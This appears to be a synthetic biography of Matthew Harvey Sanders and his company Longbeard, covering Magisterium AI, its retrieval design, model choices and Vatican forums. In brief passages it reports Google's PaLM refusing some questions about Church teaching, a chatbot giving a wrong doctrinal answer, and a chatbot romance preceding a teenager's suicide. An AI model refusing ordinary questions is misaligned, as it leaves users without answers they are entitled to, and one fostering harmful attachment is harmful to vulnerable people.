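# Matthew Harvey Sanders, founder and CEO of Longbeard: career and public positions

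## From religious studies to a digital agency for the Church

Matthew Harvey Sanders is a Canadian technology entrepreneur who founded and heads Longbeard, a for-profit company that builds artificial intelligence products for Catholics. He is best known for Magisterium AI, which has answered questions about Catholicism since 2023 and cites the Church texts behind its answers. For its first eight years, Longbeard was a design and technology agency whose clients included Church bodies. Before Longbeard, Sanders majored in religious studies, attended a seminary and worked at the Archdiocese of Toronto.

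Sanders's product is named after the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, but has no share in that authority, which the pope and the bishops exercise. Magisterial documents are the texts that carry it, such as papal encyclicals, the decrees of councils and the Catechism. The Holy See, often called "the Vatican", is the Church's central government, headed by the pope. A dicastery is one of its departments, roughly like a ministry in a state. Below that level, the Church is divided into dioceses, each a territory with its own bishop. An archdiocese is a diocese of higher rank, usually around a large city, led by an archbishop. The pope chooses the archbishop, but the archdiocese runs its own offices with its own staff. It therefore matters when reading Sanders's biography that a job at the Archdiocese of Toronto is a Church job but not a Vatican one.

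### Conversion and seminary

Nearly everything public about Sanders's early life comes from interviews he gave after Magisterium AI had brought him attention. He was 43 when The Catholic Register's *There are two divergent roads* appeared in July 2025, and 44 in Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* (2026), which puts his birth around 1982 and his student years in the early 2000s.

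Sanders, who did not grow up Catholic, told Deseret News (2026) that he was a sceptical evangelical in his twenties when a University of Toronto class on the history of the Catholic Church drew him towards the faith. He was reluctant, troubled by the problem of evil, the place of Mary in Catholic prayer, and the doctrine of papal infallibility, which holds that the pope cannot err when he solemnly defines a teaching. He was also troubled by relics, the remains of saints that Catholics venerate. "A skull at the church — it just seemed a little silly to me," he recalled.

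Sanders told the story more philosophically in November 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, a podcast interview with host Nathan Labenz. He said he began with "persistent, big questions" that the physical sciences did not answer satisfactorily. He majored in religious studies, looked at what the various religions offered, and concluded that the Catholic answers were the best thought through. Much of what persuaded him came from two writers he called "way smarter than me": Augustine, the North African bishop of the fourth and fifth centuries, and Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who set out Christian doctrine as a series of argued questions.

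He was also drawn to the Catholic view that science and theology cannot ultimately contradict each other, since God is the author of both. On that view, an apparent conflict is a reason to keep studying. Sanders still relies on this view, which he says is why he is completely confident that whatever people use AI to discover will only deepen their appreciation of God and creation.

The versions differ more in emphasis than in fact. Forbes reports that he was raised Protestant, had been curious about Catholicism since high school, and was set on converting by college, which fits with both the history class and the religious studies major. The published accounts do not give the year he entered the Church, or the name and date of his degree, if he finished one. They also do not say outright that he majored in religious studies at the University of Toronto, though he very probably did, since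 he took the history class there.

In these interviews, he returns to how hard it was to get an answer. The priests he approached were too busy, and he could hardly call one with every new question. He knew few other people to ask, and Google gave conflicting answers. He had the same problem in Washington, where he became a seminarian, a man training for the priesthood, at Catholic University. The scholarship around him seemed out of reach, and he told Deseret News he had doubted that he would ever understand enough of Catholicism to teach it or to help people as their pastor.

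Sanders has told this story only since he began selling a product that answers questions about Catholicism, and the story suits that product. This is a reason to be careful about the emphasis, but it gives little reason to doubt the substance, since many converts would recognise the difficulty he describes.

He did not become a priest. He entered seminary and later left, according to Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, which draws on a profile by the Canadian broadcaster CBC and gives neither dates nor a reason for his leaving. Deseret News calls him a former Canadian infantry officer but gives no rank, regiment or years, so it is unclear whether he served before or after seminary.

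### The Toronto post

Sanders's former employer, the Archdiocese of Toronto, also confirms the connection. Its *A Closer Look at Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a question-and-answer piece with Sanders about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, introduces him as someone who "worked with the Archdiocese of Toronto's Office of Spiritual Affairs", but doesn't give his job title or the years he worked there.

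Two sources describe his duties differently. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that he had worked for an archdiocese, "in large part, which was responsible for enforcing doctrine". He may have meant his own job, his office or the archdiocese as a whole, and he gave no example. Judging only from that phrase, the work presumably included checking that what people teach in the Church's name agrees with what the Church teaches. According to Catholic Stand, he worked with abuse cases. One office could well have handled both kinds of work, and one employee could have done both.

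Sanders says he learned from the doctrinal work how difficult Catholicism is for ordinary people to understand, and how much of the Church's intellectual tradition never reaches them. From the abuse cases he learned to distinguish the claims of the faith from the failures of its institutions, and he came to think that intellectual, moral and spiritual isolation is at the root of many of the Church's crises. According to Catholic Stand, Magisterium AI is partly his response to that isolation.

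Sanders almost certainly worked under Cardinal Thomas Collins, for many years the archbishop of Toronto, though the evidence is a garbled line in the podcast transcript. In the podcast, Sanders credits Collins with a saying to the effect that people who know where they are going are likely to get there. The transcript at that point has "Cardinal Collins, male boss teachers always say", which reads naturally as a mistranscription of "my old boss used to always say".

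Collins became archbishop in 2007, according to The College of Cardinals Report, and Catholic-Hierarchy's *Thomas Christopher Cardinal Collins* dates his retirement to 11 February 2023. If the reconstruction is right, Sanders's post overlapped with those sixteen years, most likely after the seminary and before he started his company in 2015. An archbishop is the boss of everyone who works in his offices, so the remark does not show that the two men worked closely together.

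No dated source shows Sanders working in Catholic media before he founded Longbeard, though the agency later sold a good deal of media work.

### Longbeard as an agency

Longbeard was founded in 2015, the year given in its company profile and in Jenny Snarski's report for the *Catholic Herald* of the Diocese of Superior in Wisconsin. The date also agrees with Sanders's remark in November 2025 that the company had "been around for 10 years". All of this probably goes back to the company, so it amounts to one good source. The origin of the name is less clear. Labenz touched on it when he asked about the company, but Sanders went on to the history without explaining it.

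Sanders founded Longbeard to help the Church catch up in its use of the internet. He says the Church has usually been quick to adopt new means of communication, from monks copying books in their scriptoria to the printing press, radio and television, but that with the internet "we were a little bit slow". He believed technology would be central to the Church's mission of spreading the faith.

The agency's own advertising was broader than this recollection. In *Customer Spotlight*, a promotional interview published by the web-hosting firm Media Temple, Longbeard described its mission as "to help good people, do good work, better", and its typical client as an organisation that promotes peace and harmony. In a listing on Virtuous, a maker of fundraising software for charities, it called itself a digital marketing and creative agency for "forces for good in the world". The listing ranges from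 the Holy See to unnamed companies in aerospace and AI. Longbeard was an agency with a Catholic core that also took, or at least wanted, other business, though Sanders may have seen its purpose all along as the narrower one he now gives.

Descriptions of Longbeard's location also vary. In the Media Temple interview, the company says it has staff in Toronto, Rome, Cape Town and Phoenix, and mentions clients in North America, Europe and Africa. The Catholic Register called it Toronto-based in July 2025, while Longbeard's company profile now lists its headquarters in Irving, Texas. This may be why Edward Pentin, in *Magisterium AI*, describes a "U.S.-based" company led by a "U.S. entrepreneur". Sanders is Canadian, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026).

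The agency sold strategy, technical and design services, according to the Virtuous listing. Strategy covered digital marketing, social media management, online fundraising, branding, and "digital recruiting/vocations", meaning the search for people who might become priests, monks or nuns. The technical services were websites, applications and advice on cloud infrastructure. The design work was for both screen and print, and included logos, magazines, banners and film posters. The listing mentions AI only as an industry that some clients belonged to.

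Longbeard told Media Temple that clients of this kind were difficult to design for because their identities had formed over centuries, and the designers wanted to give them a modern style without losing those identities. Often the hardest part was getting a client to trust that the agency was pushing it out of its comfort zone for its own good. Any design firm might say this to a friendly interviewer, but the patience involved would have been useful later, when Sanders had to persuade bishops to take an interest in a chatbot.

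### Supplier to the Holy See

Longbeard's best-documented agency commission is the website of the Migrants and Refugees Section. The section's *Privacy Policy* describes it as "a small action-oriented Vatican office personally directed by Pope Francis". The section belonged to a new department for human development, and Francis strengthened it by naming two under-secretaries, the Canadian Jesuit Michael Czerny and the Italian priest Fabio Baggio, as America magazine reported in December 2016. The site gathered stories, papal messages, examples of good practice and material on the Global Compact, the United Nations agreement on migration. It also took mailing-list sign-ups and donations. Its pages carry the footer "Built by Longbeard". A photograph in Tom Thomas's *It's Time to Learn the Teachings of the Church Through AI*, an interview for the site Indian Catholic Matters, shows Sanders presenting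 at the launch with Czerny, by then a cardinal, present. How Longbeard won the work, what it charged and how many people used the site are not public.

When Media Temple asked about a dream partnership, Longbeard answered that it already had one: "It's a fun thought that we can count the Pope as a client." That is close to accurate, since Francis directed the section himself. But descriptions of Sanders tend to blur the difference between having the pope as a client and holding a post under him. Sanders himself has spoken of the company's path to Rome and "working for the Holy Father and different dicasteries". Catholic Futurist's *Matthew Harvey Sanders* describes him as "collaborating with Vatican institutions". Deseret News writes that he first came to Rome a decade ago to help the Church bring its technology up to date, which readers could easily take to mean that he was a Vatican official.

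The guest biography in Musings of Old Curmudgeon's *He Made ChatGPT Learn Everything About Catholicism* (2026) is more exact, crediting him with designing and developing digital platforms for the Vatican Observatory and the migrants office. This was contract work, and none of these profiles mentions an appointment in the Holy See. His Toronto post is the only Church post that an employer confirms. The contracts did not lead to an endorsement of Magisterium AI, which Longbeard made next. Sanders told Deseret News that the Church has never objected to it, but that there is no official agreement either.

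### The Oriental Institute's library

A commission from the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome, a Jesuit-run academic institution for the study of Eastern Christianity, led the agency towards AI. The institute's library was open to anyone who could get to Rome, but Sanders told Thomas that very few people could because the journey was so expensive. The institute asked Longbeard how it could make the collection available to more of the world.

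Longbeard responded with Magisterium AI and, later, Vulgate, a tool that turns whole libraries into searchable, translatable text. An agency would usually have offered a better website, perhaps with scanned pages and a catalogue. With Longbeard's tools, readers with an internet connection could query the institute's holdings in their own language. In other interviews, Sanders traces Magisterium AI to the release of ChatGPT and to his own troubles as a convert. Both accounts can be true if the institute supplied the problem and ChatGPT the means. Longbeard had considered AI earlier, after working with Google on technology for the Vatican, but set the idea aside because the uses it saw for the Church cost too much.

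The institute began digitising 1,000 documents from its archives for the new database, including one of the largest collections of Syriac manuscripts outside Syria. Several Eastern churches worship in Syriac, a form of Aramaic. The institute's rector, David Nazar, said in ChurchLeaders' *Artificial Intelligence Program Poised To Shake up Catholic Education, Doctrine* that research that had taken ten years, across some 400 documents and manuscripts, could now take a month or a week. He said this while the scanning was still under way, so it was a client's forecast. No published count shows how many scholars have since used the collection from abroad.

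The institute remained a client. In April 2024 it hosted a conference on AI and the Church that showcased two Longbeard products, as the USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* reported, and in 2026 Sanders was still searching its shelves for books to add. By then Longbeard was no longer an agency. Sanders says the company dropped its agency work after the first rush of users to Magisterium AI in July 2023 so that it could work only on Catholic AI.

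## The move into AI and the company Sanders runs now

Sanders has given two accounts of why Longbeard built Magisterium AI. Speaking to Thomas, he cited the Pontifical Oriental Institute's request about its library. According to the USCCB, he said at the institute's forum in April 2024 that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions and Longbeard wondered whether it could do better.

The two accounts are compatible, but the ChatGPT story better explains what Longbeard first released, while the institute's request better explains Vulgate and the scanning that followed. The service started in July 2023 with a database of 456 documents, including the Bible and the Catechism, according to The Pillar's *Theology and the machine* (2023). People could already read those two without travelling to Rome, and the institute was still scanning its own holdings for the database a month later. The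 institute was nonetheless close to the project early on. Its rector, Nazar, also chaired the service's scholarly advisory committee, according to Charles Igwe on the site Trinitas News. According to Forbes, Sanders also saw a business opportunity when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### The July 2023 launch

Magisterium AI began as a research project. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that he put it online in July 2023 only to widen the group of testers. A Catholic news network heard about it and he agreed to an interview, which he now calls "stupid". The interview spread, visitors crashed the site, and his team could not get it running again.

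He does not name the network, but it may have been EWTN, which owns the National Catholic Register. Pentin quoted him in the Register as saying the project "could be a game changer" for the Church. The Pillar had quoted nearly the same phrase by 24 July.

Magisterium AI ran short of computing power in 2023. It used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had so little capacity that only large corporate customers got as much as Longbeard needed. Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher at the Pontifical Lateran University who chaired the service's product advisory board, appealed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman made a call, and the service was back the next day. This account relies on Sanders's word, given two years later. He doubts that Longbeard would have got this far without Altman's help.

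Sanders took the rush of visitors as a sign of demand and dropped the agency business. The biography published with Sanders (2025), an Advent lecture he gave in London, even says that he launched Longbeard in 2023, which is eight years late for the company but right for the business it is in now. (In the lecture he also calls Cardinal Thomas Collins "my old boss", which clears up the garbled line in the podcast transcript.)

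### How the service answers a question

Magisterium AI looks much like ChatGPT on screen, but other software chooses the text the language model receives before it writes anything. Sanders calls the service a "compound AI system" because the language model is only one component. Ang (2025) uses the same term in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*.

The first step is retrieval, in which the system searches Longbeard's own library, not the open internet, for passages relevant to the user's question. Searches of this kind usually match meaning rather than exact words. Software converts every passage into a long list of numbers in advance, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, and then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A question about Islam can therefore return a paragraph that mentions Muslims but never uses the word "Islam".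 Users can choose between Magisterial Mode, which covers official teaching, and Scholarly Mode, which adds the Bible, biblical commentaries and writers such as Aquinas and Augustine.

A search like this cannot answer some questions. A model cannot work out on its own which readings the Church has set for today's Mass, or what belongs to today's Divine Office, the Church's daily round of prayer, so Longbeard wrote separate tools to supply that information. On the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, the system always gives the model the relevant documents.

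The service then sends the passages to the language model, along with the question and a set of standing instructions, called a prompt, that Longbeard keeps revising. The model writes its answer from this material, and the service lists the sources. When Sanders asked it at the 2024 forum what the Church says about Islam, it replied that the Church "regards Muslims with esteem", elaborated, and linked to six magisterial documents.

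Longbeard also uses a set of test questions to decide whether a new model is good enough to adopt. Checking live answers is harder, and in November 2025 Sanders was still working on what he called a "super-judge", a model that would score every answer and flag the doubtful ones for his staff. In the meantime he relied partly on complaints. He had courted the hierarchy first because he wanted early users who would notice and report poor answers.

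Larrey told Religion News Service in August 2023 that the service was "never going to give you a wrong or false answer", but Catholic News Service found a wrong answer in April 2024. Asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, the service answered "no", although recent Vatican guidance let priests judge when such a blessing might be opportune. The library may have lacked the new document, the search may have missed it, or the model may have misread it. Citations offer little protection against such an error, because a reader who follows them may well find older documents that support the answer. Sanders advised talking to a human being if an answer seems imperfect, but that only helps people who can tell when an answer is wrong.

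### Why the library grew

Longbeard had expected people to ask what the Church teaches, but within three weeks of the launch, according to Forbes, they were asking about their own lives. Sanders sums up the typical request as "Here's what's going on in my life. What would the church say to me?" To answer, a model has to apply a principle from the Catechism to a particular marriage or illness, which the models of 2023 did badly.

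He says this caused "a bit of a crisis" in the company, which had promised not to lead people astray. It considered shutting the service down until the technology improved, but kept it going, reasoning that users would only return to ChatGPT, which was worse. He gave Thomas a calmer account, saying the questions were "pretty run-of-the-mill", though he was fascinated by how many people were interested in exorcism.

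The remedy was to add more text, especially papal homilies and general audiences. Sanders realised that popes had been using these for centuries to apply doctrine to ordinary life. In the general audiences, they condense difficult theology into an address of about ten minutes. With enough of these texts in the library, the model had worked examples to draw on. Sanders says they made a huge difference, but he gave no test scores from before and after.

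He remembers about 600 documents at launch, while The Pillar's count was 456. By April 2024 there were over 5,700 magisterial documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, and by November 2025 the total had passed 28,000. These counts are only a rough guide to size, because a single "document" can be as short as a homily or as long as a set of books.

### A succession of models

Longbeard uses other companies' language models to write the answers, and it has changed models several times. It started with OpenAI, then tried Google's PaLM, which Sanders found "unbelievably woke" and which refused to answer some questions about Church teaching. It used Anthropic's Claude for a while, then moved to Google's Gemini, which did well on the tests Sanders cared about, such as tests of how often a model makes things up and whether it can find one detail in a very long text.

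By November 2025 the service was running on an open model, which anyone can download and run. Sanders called it only "OSS", so it was probably gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released that August. He rented computing power from Groq, which specialises in running models fast, because Longbeard had to serve other companies' apps as well as its own. He had also tested Chinese open models. He found little censorship except on topics involving the Communist Party, but the models sometimes started answering in Chinese, and he decided to avoid them.

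Sanders said at the time that he would switch again "in a heartbeat" if another model did better on his tests. Forbes reported in May 2026 that the service relies on Gemini and GPT models, so he may have switched.

Some of the company's advertising is therefore misleading. A post on Longbeard's LinkedIn page warns teachers that a secular AI with a "Catholic wrapper" isn't enough, and describes Magisterium AI as "trained exclusively on authoritative Church documents". By Sanders's own account, the service is a secular model that reads Church documents before it answers. That makes it a secular AI with a Catholic wrapper too, though a substantial and careful one.

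### Vulgate and the scanning project

Filling a library of this size required an automated system, Vulgate. It converts scanned pages into text and indexes the text by meaning, so a search can connect a twelfth-century homily with a twentieth-century decree of canon law.

Many of the scans come from the Alexandria Digitization Hub in Rome, which Longbeard runs with the Pontifical Gregorian University after a pilot at the Oriental Institute. Robotic scanners turn the pages of rare books and manuscripts, some of which, Sanders says, nobody has opened in a hundred years. He wants to fully automate the process. Nazar is also involved, as the Gregorian's administrative director, according to Catholic Futurist's *Unlocking the Church's Ancient Libraries with AI*. Longbeard promotes that podcast on its home page alongside its own products, so it is not an independent source on the project.

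In February 2026 The Catholic Herald (2026), a London magazine unconnected with the Wisconsin diocesan paper, announced that Vulgate would index its 137-year archive. The magazine keeps ownership and hopes to earn money from premium subscriptions and licensing.

### Ephrem

Sanders does not think that models built by others will ever be good enough. He first tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on specialist text. In his experience this can give a model the right personality, but he gave it up because the results did not hold up on unusual questions. He also worries that a general model is always predicting what the user wants to hear. Even if it answers faithfully 99 per cent of the time, he fears, one crazy reply posted on Twitter could make everyone question the brand. He concluded that only a model trained from scratch would be truly aligned, meaning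 faithful to Church teaching.

Ephrem is his attempt at such a model. The second version has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which makes it small enough to run on a home computer. Church texts alone do not teach a model to reason well or to understand Korean, which takes a great deal of general text. Longbeard therefore added heavily filtered outside data, then trained the model to draw on its Catholic material for the substance of an answer and on the rest for language. Sanders called this "a messy process". Longbeard had to compromise, for example by settling for six languages instead of twenty, and it tested the model at each stage to make sure that new data had not damaged it. An outside partner, which Sanders would not name, supplied much of the expertise.

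Training Ephrem "from scratch" therefore still means using secular texts as well as Catholic ones. Its secular data is smaller and cleaner than Gemini's, but getting the model to rely on the right part of its training is still a problem.

Sanders said in November 2025 that Ephrem 2 beat any comparable model on fidelity by an order of magnitude, then immediately corrected this to 50 per cent better than the next competitor. Longbeard measured this on internal benchmarks that he considers probably the best in the world for the Catholic faith. He did not name the competitors or describe the questions, so the figure is hard to use. A year later, he told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, that the Vatican's new AI commission could help establish an authoritative Catholic benchmark that would be better than any one institution's.

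A rival's experiment suggests that good instructions may achieve much of what Sanders wants from a new model. True Catholic AI, a chatbot service built by a UX designer, put 50 questions to five general models and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5, deducting points when a reply treated dogma as one opinion among many. Before those deductions, the top four scored between 3.60 and 3.69, so their replies seem to have stated the teaching fairly accurately but hedged it. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with a final score of 1.62. The designer then gave Haiku a 2,700-line charter of Catholic doctrine as standing instructions, with no extra training, and it scored 4.99.

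He made both the benchmark and the charter, a conflict of interest that he discloses. A charter is likely to do well on a test written by the same person. Fifty questions are also too few to show much about the rare failures that worry Sanders. Still, the jump is very large. To justify the expense of Ephrem, Longbeard would have to show that Ephrem beats a general model with good instructions and a good library, which is roughly what Magisterium AI already is.

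The third version was due by the end of 2025. Longbeard planned to run it alongside the existing system, give it the unusual questions, and release it if it could handle them. There is no later account of the training run taking place. When Sanders spoke in London on 5 December, he described Ephrem mostly as a vision of a household assistant that would keep a family's emails and health records at home, remove the user's identity from any question it passed to a larger model, and flag replies that conflicted with Church teaching.

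An April 2026 copy of Longbeard's home page still listed Ephrem for release that year. By June the date was 2027, and ThePrint described it as a personal spiritual companion that would offer prayers, readings and saints. Ephrem may well be released, but its planned date and purpose have kept changing.

### The business

Longbeard is a privately held, for-profit company. Sanders says it committed from the start to the principle that nobody should have to pay for access to the Church's heritage, so basic questions are free. In November 2025, a paid plan with extras such as biblical commentary and a voice mode started at $3.99 a month. He kept the price low to avoid shutting out users in poorer countries. The company then had about 22 staff.

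He acknowledged that profit depends on Ephrem. As long as Longbeard pays other companies to run its models, costs rise with use, while a small model of its own would be much cheaper. The delay is therefore a commercial problem as well as a technical one. In the longer run he expects to earn more from recommendations than from subscriptions. A publisher would put its catalogue through Vulgate, and Magisterium AI would answer a user's question from its own library, then point the user to a relevant book or video. This would give Longbeard a financial interest in what it recommends to people who ask religious questions.

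Other developers can also build on Magisterium AI. The best-known customer is Hallow, which Sanders calls the world's largest prayer app and whose chat feature runs on Longbeard's system. He had a defensive reason for opening it up, since journalists called him when other people's Catholic chatbots gave absurd answers.

Most audience figures come from the company. In 2024 Sanders told The Christian Post (*Catholic AI chatbot seeks to ensure fidelity to Church teaching*) that over 180,000 people were using the service and that all the growth had come from word of mouth or press coverage. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported the company's claim of up to 100,000 monthly users.

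| Date | Documents | Countries | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 456 | – | – | The Pillar |
| August 2023 | – | 125 | – | Religion News Service |
| April 2024 | 5,700 magisterial, 2,300 other | 150 | – | USCCB |
| 2024 | – | 165 | 180,000 | The Christian Post |
| July 2025 | 27,000 | – | up to 100,000 a month | The Washington Post |
| November 2025 | 28,000 | 165 | – | The Cognitive Revolution |
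| December 2025 | 29,000 | 165 | – | Sanders |
| April 2026 | 25,115 magisterial, 4,344 other | 185 | – | Longbeard |
| May 2026 | 32,000 | – | "millions" | Forbes (documents); Musings of an Old Curmudgeon (users) |

The country count is a weak measure of use, since one visitor is enough to add a country. The user figures are more useful but harder to compare, because the 180,000 is probably everyone who had tried the service by then, while the 100,000 is a monthly peak. The "millions" figure is unsourced and comes from the blurb for an interview. It may include people who reach the system through Hallow, or it may just be loose writing. On the firmer numbers, Magisterium AI had a substantial audience for a religious reference tool in 2025, though a tiny one compared with the general chatbots.

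Even less is public about Longbeard's funding. PulseAugur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M* reports a $3 million investment in its headline, but it is a machine-written summary that names no investor. Longbeard has not confirmed the sum, nor has Sanders in his interviews. The company's LinkedIn page lists 11 to 50 employees. Besides Magisterium AI and Vulgate, Longbeard offers Christendom, a platform for Catholic video and podcast makers.

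Sanders was still running Longbeard in November 2026. On 16 November, Shiner called him the company's founder and CEO in Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for many years. Three days later, Clarke (2026) interviewed him as Longbeard's founder in *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world* for America magazine.

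## Organising forums and advising in Rome

Sanders has organised conferences in and around the Vatican since at least 2019, when Longbeard was still an agency. The earlier ones belonged to Humanity 2.0, a foundation that set out to remove obstacles to human flourishing. In 2024 he added the Builders AI Forum, which is much closer to Longbeard's business. Through both, he has met cardinals and Vatican officials, though hosting them does not in itself make him their adviser.

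### Humanity 2.0

Sanders founded Humanity 2.0 with Morad Fareed, a co-founder of the wellness company Delos. Sanders became chief executive of Humanity 2.0, and Philip Larrey, the priest who later appealed to Sam Altman on Longbeard's behalf, became chairman. It is unclear whether Larrey was also a founder.

Humanity 2.0's stated mission is to identify "impediments to human flourishing" and get companies, public bodies and faith groups to remove them together. Philosophers use "flourishing" to mean a life that goes well as a whole. In his opening address at the 2019 forum, printed in ESG News' *Matthew Sanders and Fr. Philip Larrey Deliver Opening Address at Humanity 2.0*, Sanders compared the usual way of tackling human problems to whack-a-mole. He argued that nobody can say what the worst impediments are without first knowing what flourishing requires. The foundation therefore started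 Project Vision, led by the Dominican priest Ezra Sullivan, to work out the ingredients of flourishing, find the main impediments and rank them.

In this plan, the Church was a network through which a good solution could spread widely. Sanders told the audience that it supports over 140,000 schools and manages about 26 per cent of the world's healthcare facilities. He called Humanity 2.0 itself a "secular foundation", set up that way so that it could work with people of any belief.

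According to Crux, the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development supported the foundation, though it is not clear whether that meant money, help with the venue or just goodwill. The dicastery was also Longbeard's client, since the migrants office was part of it.

The forum of 10 May 2019 took place at the Teutonic College in the Vatican. Sanders sent 400 invitations against a forecast that 5 per cent would accept, and 40 per cent of those invited came, according to ESG News' *CEO of Humanity 2.0 Discusses How to Achieve Human Flourishing*, which would be about 160 people. ESG News is a friendly source, as its president, Matthew Bird, conducted the interview and sits on the foundation's advisory board. Crux, which also covered the day, is on the forum's list of participating organisations. The published programme names dozens of speakers, so there is little doubt that the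 event was substantial, but no independent source has confirmed the attendance.

Much of the morning was about maternal health, the first project of the Humanity 2.0 Lab, which Fareed ran. Sanders was astonished that there was no good standard for getting the best outcome from a pregnancy, and complained that maternal health received less funding and attention than male pattern baldness. The speakers included the dean of Harvard's school of public health and a former president of Malta. In the afternoon Larrey presented a planned School of Business Ethics, which would train and advise companies.

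Google, Cisco and the American hospital group Dignity Health were among the sponsors. Humanity 2.0's programme for the day also included a panel called "Emerging Tech for Good", with Sanders as moderator. At least three of its six panellists came from the smaller sponsors BurstIQ, Uulala and Pledgecamp.

Sanders meant to make emerging technology the theme for 2020, but it became central to the forums only later. The forum of 3–4 November 2022 met at the Casina Pio IV, the villa in the Vatican Gardens that houses the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Its sponsors were the Ford Foundation, ESG News, the Laudato Si' Challenge and FTX EU, the European arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy the following week. Humanity 2.0's programme lists no session on AI, and ChatGPT was not released until later that month. Speakers discussed how to define flourishing, whether an economy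 should aim at it, and what a shared definition would change for investors and philanthropists.

By the forum of 23–24 May 2024, held at the same villa, AI figured in two of the four themes. Larrey spoke on the perils and opportunities of new technology, and Sanders chaired a panel on getting beyond the "doom and boom binary". A later session covered the economics of AI and robotics. SingularityNET, an AI company, was a sponsor, and its chief operating officer sat on Sanders's panel.

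The clearest product of this work is a document, or at least a presentation, called the Human Flourishing Framework 2.0, which the researcher Ron Ivey introduced in 2024. At the same forum, according to Humanity 2.0's programme, Sanders presented "phase 2" of Project Vision, on identifying and ranking impediments. He had described the same task in 2019, so the foundation was still working out which impediments to remove five years later. Neither the maternal health lab nor the School of Business Ethics appears in the 2022 or 2024 programme. Sanders had also hoped that executives would continue the conversation about ethics at their headquarters. Some may have done so, but this is very hard to trace.

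The foundation may now be dormant. Its last known forum was in 2024, and its advisory board page still lists David Nazar as rector of the Oriental Institute, although he has since moved to a wider post. USC Dornsife's *Religion + Technology* lists Ivey as managing director of a "Humanity 2.0 Institute", so he may have continued part of the work. But that page is undated and probably a few years old, since it lists Larrey at the Lateran University, where he worked before Boston College.

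### The Builders AI Forum

The Builders AI Forum dates from 2024, according to EWTN News' *‘We are all impacted by AI but nobody’s listening’ to one another* (2026). The Pontifical Gregorian University hosted the first meeting at the Casina Pio IV, and the 2025 and 2026 meetings were at the university. The Gregorian is also Longbeard's partner in the Alexandria scanning project.

Sources differ on who organises the forum. The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Building Catholic AI*, a calendar entry for the 2025 meeting, lists the university as organiser, while *Fórum no Vaticano reúne gigantes da IA católica para moldar futuro* (Reed, 2026) names Longbeard. Most likely the university provides the venue and lends its name, and Longbeard does much of the work. A caption in Shiner's article calls Sanders the forum's founder. By 2026 the forum had its own chief executive, Vincent Higgins.

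The forum's stated aim is to build "a new interdisciplinary community of practice" around AI products that serve the Church's mission. It invites Catholic AI companies, venture capitalists, angel investors, researchers, bishops and Vatican officials. The meetings are private, and Sanders and Nazar chose the participants in 2025, according to Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum*. Longbeard has products to sell and a model to finance, and its chief executive was helping to decide which investors, customers and churchmen would spend two days together. This is normal at a trade conference, but it makes the forum less neutral than the university's name might suggest.

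About 200 people from 160 organisations took part on 6–7 November 2025. Most came from the United States, according to the Jáki Society, whose president attended. Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025) reported that the registration list included people from Microsoft, Palantir and Goldman Sachs, as well as Catholic filmmakers. After the opening remarks, participants split into six working groups, and about half chose the one on building and scaling Catholic AI.

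A recurring problem was how to get people from an app into a parish. Sanders said that many users first meet Catholic teaching through Hallow or Magisterium AI and may then struggle to find a community. He wanted to "off-ramp" them towards a form of worship that suited them, whether a charismatic Mass or the Latin Mass. This is an unusual aim for a company that earns money when people use its products, and it counts in his favour that he raised it in front of investors.

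Another group, under Larrey, discussed a "Catholic Turing Test" that would check machines for signs of consciousness. Alan Turing's original test is for human-like intelligence. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been using the forum to get the Church's best minds to work on defining consciousness, because without a definition nobody can test for it. Larrey described the group's purpose as an "initial framing" of the issue and a search for further research.

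Pope Leo XIV sent the 2025 forum a written message, which Nazar read aloud. In the Holy See Press Office's *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum”* (2025), Leo quoted the forum's aim, thanked the organisers without naming them, and asked builders to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work. He wrote that the work "cannot be confined to research labs or investment portfolios". The message is a sign of papal interest in the forum's subject, but Leo does not mention Longbeard or approve any product in it.

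Sanders gave the opening address at the next meeting, on 5 November 2026, in the Gregorian's Collegium Maximum. The two-day programme centred on Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and covered evangelisation, health, education and building AI with proper safeguards. Reed and Shiner quote Sanders from interviews, not from the address. He told EWTN News that developers now design AI to align with a billion people, which he called impossible.

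Many of the entrepreneurs present concluded, as Longbeard already had, that Catholic companies need to train their own models. Their agreement is weak evidence that this view is right, because a forum that Longbeard organises is likely to attract people who share its outlook. Stephen Wang, the bishop of Arundel and Brighton in England, mentioned Magisterium AI when he spoke about training priests.

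Megan Garcia, who had also spoken at the 2025 forum, asked who is responsible when AI harms a child. Her son Sewell died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. She wanted outside testing of chatbots before release and a ban on companies keeping or selling children's data. Cardinal Michael Czerny, once Longbeard's client at the migrants office, complained in his opening remarks that AI affects everyone but "nobody's listening" to one another.

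The Builders AI Forum has mostly published talks. Its website offers a video playlist from 2024 and four webinars from 2025, including one on why the Church "may be key to saving civilization", but shows no sign of a technical standard, a shared dataset or a paper from the working groups. Sanders might reply that publications are the wrong measure, since he said in Rome Reports' *Building AI and bringing back reality?* (2025) that the goal was "not to build one thing, but to launch a thousand ships". By that standard, the forum succeeds if participants go home and build things, but nobody has published a count of what they have built.

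### Contacts with the Holy See

Sanders is best described as an invited guest of the Holy See who, by his own account, occasionally advises it. Nothing suggests he has been one of its appointed officials.

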